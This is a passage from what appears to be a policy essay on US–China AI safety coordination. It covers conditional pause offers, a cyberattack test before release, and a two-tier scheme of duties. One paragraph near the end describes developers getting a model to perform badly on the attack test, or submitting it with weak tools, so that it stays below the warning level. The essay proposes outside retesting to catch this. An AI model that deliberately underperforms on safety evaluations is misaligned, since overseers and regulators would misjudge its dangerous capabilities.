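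In the illustration, these companies refuse to pay 23 while a rival pays 5, but offer to move from 20 each to 8 each. That position is reasonable and more cooperative than refusing to stop under any conditions, but it is weaker than the unconditional promise they made in Seoul.

A company that makes a conditional offer gives up nothing until others meet the condition, so it could make one for the sake of its reputation without ever expecting China to agree. Outsiders can judge how serious the offer is by asking which rivals must stop, for how long, and what evidence the company would accept. A serious company could also open its own data centres to a trial inspection before asking anyone in Beijing to do the same. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is some evidence of sincerity, because the company gave up part of its lead without asking competitors for anything in return.

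The terms of a pause would be difficult to settle even between honest companies. If everyone stopped on the same day, Chinese developers would be agreeing to stay behind the American companies throughout the pause. If everyone instead stopped at the same level of ability, the Chinese companies could continue until they caught up, and the United States would lose its lead. A rule about testing and release avoids this problem because it applies to each model when that model is ready.

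Some people in China might respond to an offer, such as Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, who signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. But neither he nor Anthropic can make commitments on behalf of their governments. Competing companies might also break competition law by agreeing to stop developing a product, so a real pause would need governments to authorise it.

### When a minimum becomes a maximum

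Even if the governments overcame these obstacles and agreed that every developer must run one cyberattack test before release, safety advocates might still have reason to worry. A company that does more could cut back to the agreed test and describe itself as fully compliant. Its lawyers might advise this, because extra tests create records that a claimant could use in court. Politicians could present the problem as solved and use the international rule to argue against stricter domestic ones, such as California's law on safety frameworks.

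British safety law openly allows a company to drop back to the recognised standard in this way. The leading AI developers have already weakened promises when they thought their rivals were doing less, so they would probably notice an official document that set out the minimum required.

The worry that a common minimum would undermine existing safeguards is weaker where there are none. No binding Chinese rule requires a cyberattack test, and Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. For many developers, a minimum would raise the requirements they face. It would do the most damage if it were low and permanent, and it would be hard to revise if either country could block any change.

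### A floor with stricter duties above it

The best-known answer to this objection is to set two levels of duty. All frontier developers would meet a common minimum, and those whose models reached an agreed level of capability would face stricter duties. The EU's AI Act works in a similar way, but it starts from the amount of computing used in training. For cyberattacks, a test result would be a better trigger for the stricter duties.

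One version might look like this:

| Subject | Every frontier developer | If the model reaches the warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Runs the agreed attack test without the model's refusals | An independent laboratory repeats it |
| Notice | Reports the result to its own government before release | Both governments receive a summary |
| Release | May publish the weights | Gives defenders access first and publishes only after another test |
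| Use inside the company | Reports serious incidents | Confines the model and limits what it does without supervision |

The developer in the example release would have to run the test under either level. If its model reached the warning level, the developer would face the delay described earlier, and its government would tell the US government that the model existed. If the model failed every attempt, with or without active defenders on the network, the developer could publish it after a short report. Most developers with weaker models would have little to do, which should make the minimum easier for China and other countries to accept.

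This arrangement makes the minimum less likely to become a maximum, because a company's duties increase with its models' abilities. But developers could still treat the stricter level as the most that anyone can ask of them, and the agreed test might miss new dangers. The governments could state that the agreement does not limit stricter national laws. They could also agree that the test would get harder each year unless both voted against it, so that one country could not keep it easy by refusing to negotiate.

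Two levels also give developers a reason to stay just below the line. A company might train its model to do badly on the attack test, or submit it with poor tools. So someone other than the developer should choose the simulated network, and outsiders should retest the published weights. A surprising jump in the score would be evidence that the developer had hidden something.

American companies would become subject to the stricter duties first, because they have the most capable models. At the current lag, they would bear the extra cost alone for perhaps four to eight months before Chinese developers reached the same level. That cost would be smaller than it looks, because the leading American developers already test for these abilities and restrict access to the results, though American officials might still call it a handicap. The rule would also apply to Chinese models when they catch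 up, which American companies cannot achieve by acting alone.

Neither government has proposed a scheme like this. The dialogue on testing before release would be the natural place to raise it, if the two sides hold another round.
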